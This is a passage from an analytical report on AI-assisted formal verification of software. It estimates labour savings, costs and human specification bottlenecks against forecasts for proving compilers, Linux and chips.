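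Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. OpenNET reports that the proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq, though Keles puts the project's output at a billion. Either figure is hundreds of times the length of the seL4 proofs.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published a proof about Signal, the encrypted messaging system. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how a person guided one AI agent in writing the specifications, and a team of other agents then wrote the proofs without help. The result covers the machine code of Signal's own library and shows, among other things, that someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. This is a stronger kind of result than showing that a program doesn't crash, because the specification has to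 define secrecy.

In a smaller project, two security companies used frontier models and expert guidance to produce a proof about a complete program. The proof covers everything a Linux process does while running that program on an ordinary PC processor (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

Some AI-assisted verification still takes considerable human effort. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, verified more than 30 published algorithms, some of them difficult, but that human supervision remained important when the approach had to change. Some programs also failed verification as a whole even though Dafny had accepted each part of the proof separately, a problem that gets worse as programs grow.

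### How much labour it saves

Theorem's *lf-lean* offers one of the clearest comparisons of human effort with and without AI. The company had AI translate all 1,276 statements in a textbook on formal proof from Rocq into Lean, and prove each translation correct. The models completed 97% of this work without human help. People spent about two days on six very hard statements, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken three person-months, or about 60 working days, without AI, so AI reduced the labour roughly thirtyfold, not counting the time the company spent building its tools.

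A rough calculation for the 123 libraries gives a similar figure. OpenNET's report mentions 18,000 instructions for a typical compiled program. One such program per library makes 2.2 million instructions, which might correspond to 220,000 lines of C at ten instructions a line. If all 15 authors worked on the project full-time for a year, they verified

220,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 14,700 lines per person-year,

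or 34 times the seL4 rate of 435. The true figure could easily be two or three times higher or lower, because the number of instructions per line and the authors' time are both assumptions. The comparison also flatters the AI, because proving that a program never crashes is easier than proving, as the seL4 team did, that it does exactly what its specification says.

If AI makes each proof engineer 30 times as productive, 300 engineers can do the work of 9,000. For proofs alone, that would more than make up for the shortage ARIA's small teams face.

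### Irving's forecasts for the end of 2027

Geoffrey Irving, who leads the alignment organisation Resolution, expects much more. In June 2026, Irving gave each of three results a probability of more than 80% by the end of 2027: proofs of clang and gcc, the two compilers that build much of the world's software; a proof that Linux is memory-safe; and a proof of a whole chip inside one large company. Irving added that AI would write part of the specifications.

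The forecasts allow about a year and a half. The speed-up that each one needs over the seL4 rate is

lines of code ÷ (435 × number of people × 1.5).

The table applies this to all 300 proof engineers and to a team of 30. Apart from the total for Linux, the sizes are assumptions, because it isn't obvious which parts of a compiler need a proof, and because any one computer uses only a fraction of Linux.

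| Forecast | Lines of code | Speed-up needed with 300 people | Speed-up needed with 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clang and gcc together | 10 million (assumed) | 51 times | 510 times |
| Linux, all of it | 40 million | 200 times | 2,000 times |
| Linux, as one computer uses it | 4 million (assumed) | 20 times | 200 times |

This calculation doesn't apply to the chip forecast, because engineers describe chips in languages other than C and already use tools that are more automated. It may also be hard to tell whether the forecast has come true, because a company might not publish such a proof.

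A thirtyfold speed-up would be enough for the easiest version of the Linux forecast only if about 200 people, or two-thirds of the world's proof engineers, worked on it. Even for that version, a more realistic team of 30 would need AI to become several times better still. That much improvement is plausible. Kleppmann wrote in December 2025 that a specialist still had to guide the process, and less than a year later Google DeepMind's agents were writing proofs about Signal on their own.

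The seL4 rate is misleading for Linux in two ways. Memory safety is a much weaker property than full correctness, so the proofs should be shorter. But Linux constantly runs many tasks at once in shared memory, and OpenNET lists concurrency among the risks that Anthropic's proofs leave out. Claude has already gone beyond memory safety for one part of Linux, proving that the kernel's zlib code, which handles compressed data, follows the published standard. That is encouraging, but decompressing a file is a self-contained task, unlike managing memory for thousands of programs at once.

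Others are more cautious than Irving. In February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, which tried AI on the seL4 proofs, still described human effort as the main obstacle to larger projects. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* advises funders to treat AI that can verify more than a million lines of code as a high-risk bet, and recommends widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a safer one. It gives no probabilities, so it doesn't directly contradict Irving, but Linux is 40 times the size of its million-line threshold.

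Progress since June supports Irving's view on the proofs themselves. More than 80% still looks high for all of Linux, mainly because of concurrency, and because a proof for one version would need updating as developers change the code every day.

### What the proofs would cost

AI provers replace some of the labour, but running them costs money. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates the cost of having AI prove seL4 again. The proofs contain 70,000 to 140,000 goals (separate statements to prove), and one existing prover costs an average of $12.60 per problem, which gives a total of $0.9 million to $1.8 million. The original proof took 20 person-years, which would cost $4 million at $200,000 per person-year.

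LemmaNet is much cheaper. On a set of real C programs, it costs an average of $1.20 per goal, including $0.17 for preparation. At that price, the seL4 goals would cost between $84,000 and $168,000. This is probably an underestimate, because seL4's goals may be harder than those in LemmaNet's tests.

Applying both prices to Irving's software forecasts gives a very wide range. The table assumes that every program has as many goals per line as seL4, which now has about 10,000 lines.

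| Software | Cost at $12.60 per goal | Cost at $1.20 per goal |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | $0.9 million to $1.8 million | $84,000 to $168,000 |
| Clang and gcc (10 million lines, assumed) | $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion | $84 million to $168 million |
| Linux (40 million lines) | $3.5 billion to $7.1 billion | $340 million to $670 million |

The figures for Linux are probably too high, because proving memory safety involves fewer goals than proving full correctness, and better provers keep making proofs cheaper. For example, the prover that scored 100% on two sets of problems cost up to 31% less to run than its strongest competitor.

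Small projects can already afford this. An ARIA cybersecurity team that spent its full £1.6 million on computing could pay for about 170,000 goals at the higher price, more than seL4 has. But verifying all of a large project like Linux would cost at least three times what all the funders in the middle count spend in a year, even at the lower price. OpenAI could pay for it with less than 4% of its 2025 research budget.

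### Who writes and checks the specifications

If people still have to write the specifications, they limit how much time AI can save. Suppose people keep doing a share *s* of the original work and AI makes the rest *k* times faster. The overall speed-up is

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *k*).

If specifications take up a tenth of the work and AI makes everything else 100 times faster, the whole project goes only about nine times faster. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would go only ten times faster. All of Linux needs a 200-fold speedup, which is possible only if people do at most 0.5% of the original work. Over a year and a half, all 300 proof engineers together would have a little over a minute for each line of Linux, and a team of 30 would have seven seconds.

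The forecasts therefore depend on Irving's caveat, because they could hardly come true if people wrote all the specifications. The caveat also means that somebody could announce a proof of a compiler when no person had read everything the proof assumes.

Some projects need much more human work than others. Memory safety is a general rule that engineers can state once and apply to every program in the same language. A compiler proof needs an exact account of what every valid program means and what each type of processor does. Researchers have written dozens of incompatible accounts of the C language, and Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* describes the difficulty of combining proofs based on them as one of the field's main remaining problems.

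Existing material can supply some specifications with almost no extra work. Theorem's translation project took them from the original Rocq text, Anthropic took them from fuzzing tests, and the zlib proof used a published standard. These methods work because somebody had already written down, in some form, what the software should do. They also carry over any mistakes in the original. A proof based on a test that checks only for crashes does not rule out wrong answers.

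People still have to check the result. Nobody needs to read the Signal proofs, which contain about 6.5 million lines, but the proofs depend on 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor that do need checking. If one person can check 100 lines a day, this takes 260 working days, or a little over a year. That is manageable for software that protects so many people's messages, but it would be harder to justify for a program with few users.

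The cryptography company Succinct found specifications harder than proofs. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, and that the Succinct team spent most of its time tidying them until an auditor could follow them. Kleppmann expects specifications to be far quicker to write than proofs once were. Both can be true, because a task that used to be a small part of the work can become the slowest part once AI does the rest.

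Mathematicians have run into the same problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The Xena blog counts about 38 papers whose code doesn't state the main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Another AI-written proof covers the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry. The theorem's statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

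Testing can reduce the amount that people have to read. In the same project as the 123 libraries, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and proved that it followed a formal description of the language. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one, and 99.95% gave the same result. The rest, around 850 programs, were known edge cases. This is strong evidence that the description was right, but the comparison was possible only because a working Python interpreter already existed.

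The head of Claude Code reported that a few short prompts had led to 16 sets of bug fixes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) agree that AI and formal methods together are excellent at finding bugs. But they argue that a run done entirely by AI doesn't yet show that the code is correct, because the AI also wrote the specification. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification and benefits if customers believe this, but the argument is sound.

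### Tools for many agents, and access to the best models

Proof assistants were developed around people who might write a few thousand lines a year. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Lean's mathematics library. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform designed at Columbia University and elsewhere. It tracks which theorems depend on which, so that dozens of agents can choose what to prove next and reuse one another's results.

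ARIA's revised programme funds tools of this kind, and experience with Prove2Me suggests that this was a good choice. A small public investment in shared tools could greatly improve what everyone's agents can do. The risk is that others will build these tools first, which is why ARIA dropped its machine-learning award.

Much of the tooling still has to be built. One Lean proof already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura says that the current way of rechecking proofs with independent checkers doesn't work at that size. Tools that turn a program into a list of goals haven't yet scaled up inside proof assistants either, according to a talk published by Lean (2026). Even running the official checker can require special equipment. The mathematician who first tried to check the Fermat proof on his own computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

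Access to models is the other constraint. The Fermat proof used an internal Anthropic model, which generated about six billion tokens (short pieces of text). At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, that output would cost $150,000, not counting the text the agents read. A university group could afford that for one important proof, but it couldn't have bought access to the same model at the time.

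The disadvantage may not last long. Anthropic describes the model as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. In a smaller experiment, its researchers used three personal subscriptions to prove another well-known theorem in three days. Several developers also offer academics free or discounted access.

### Whether the gap narrows or moves

AI provers reduce the shortage of people who can write proofs, but they don't necessarily narrow the gap between guaranteed-safe AI research and frontier development, because frontier developers also use AI to speed up their research. If both become 30 times as productive, the ratio between them stays the same. The gap narrows only if AI helps more with proofs than with machine learning. This is plausible because proof checkers give immediate, reliable feedback, which experiments on new models don't.

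The work also now depends more on computing, where the AI developers' advantage is greatest. Two of the largest software verification results of 2026 came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind rather than from a public programme. Both belong in the middle count because the work was aimed at software security, but the developers chose which software to verify.

AI provers help less with the work in the narrow count. A team that wants to verify an AI controller for a power grid can now expect to get its proofs with little effort, once it has a world model. But a grid has no equivalent of the Python interpreter, which a team could run 1.7 million times to check its description. Operators' records cover only conditions that have already occurred, and simulators share many of the assumptions that need checking. AI can draft a model from manuals and measurements, but engineers who know the grid still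 have to decide whether it includes everything that could go wrong.
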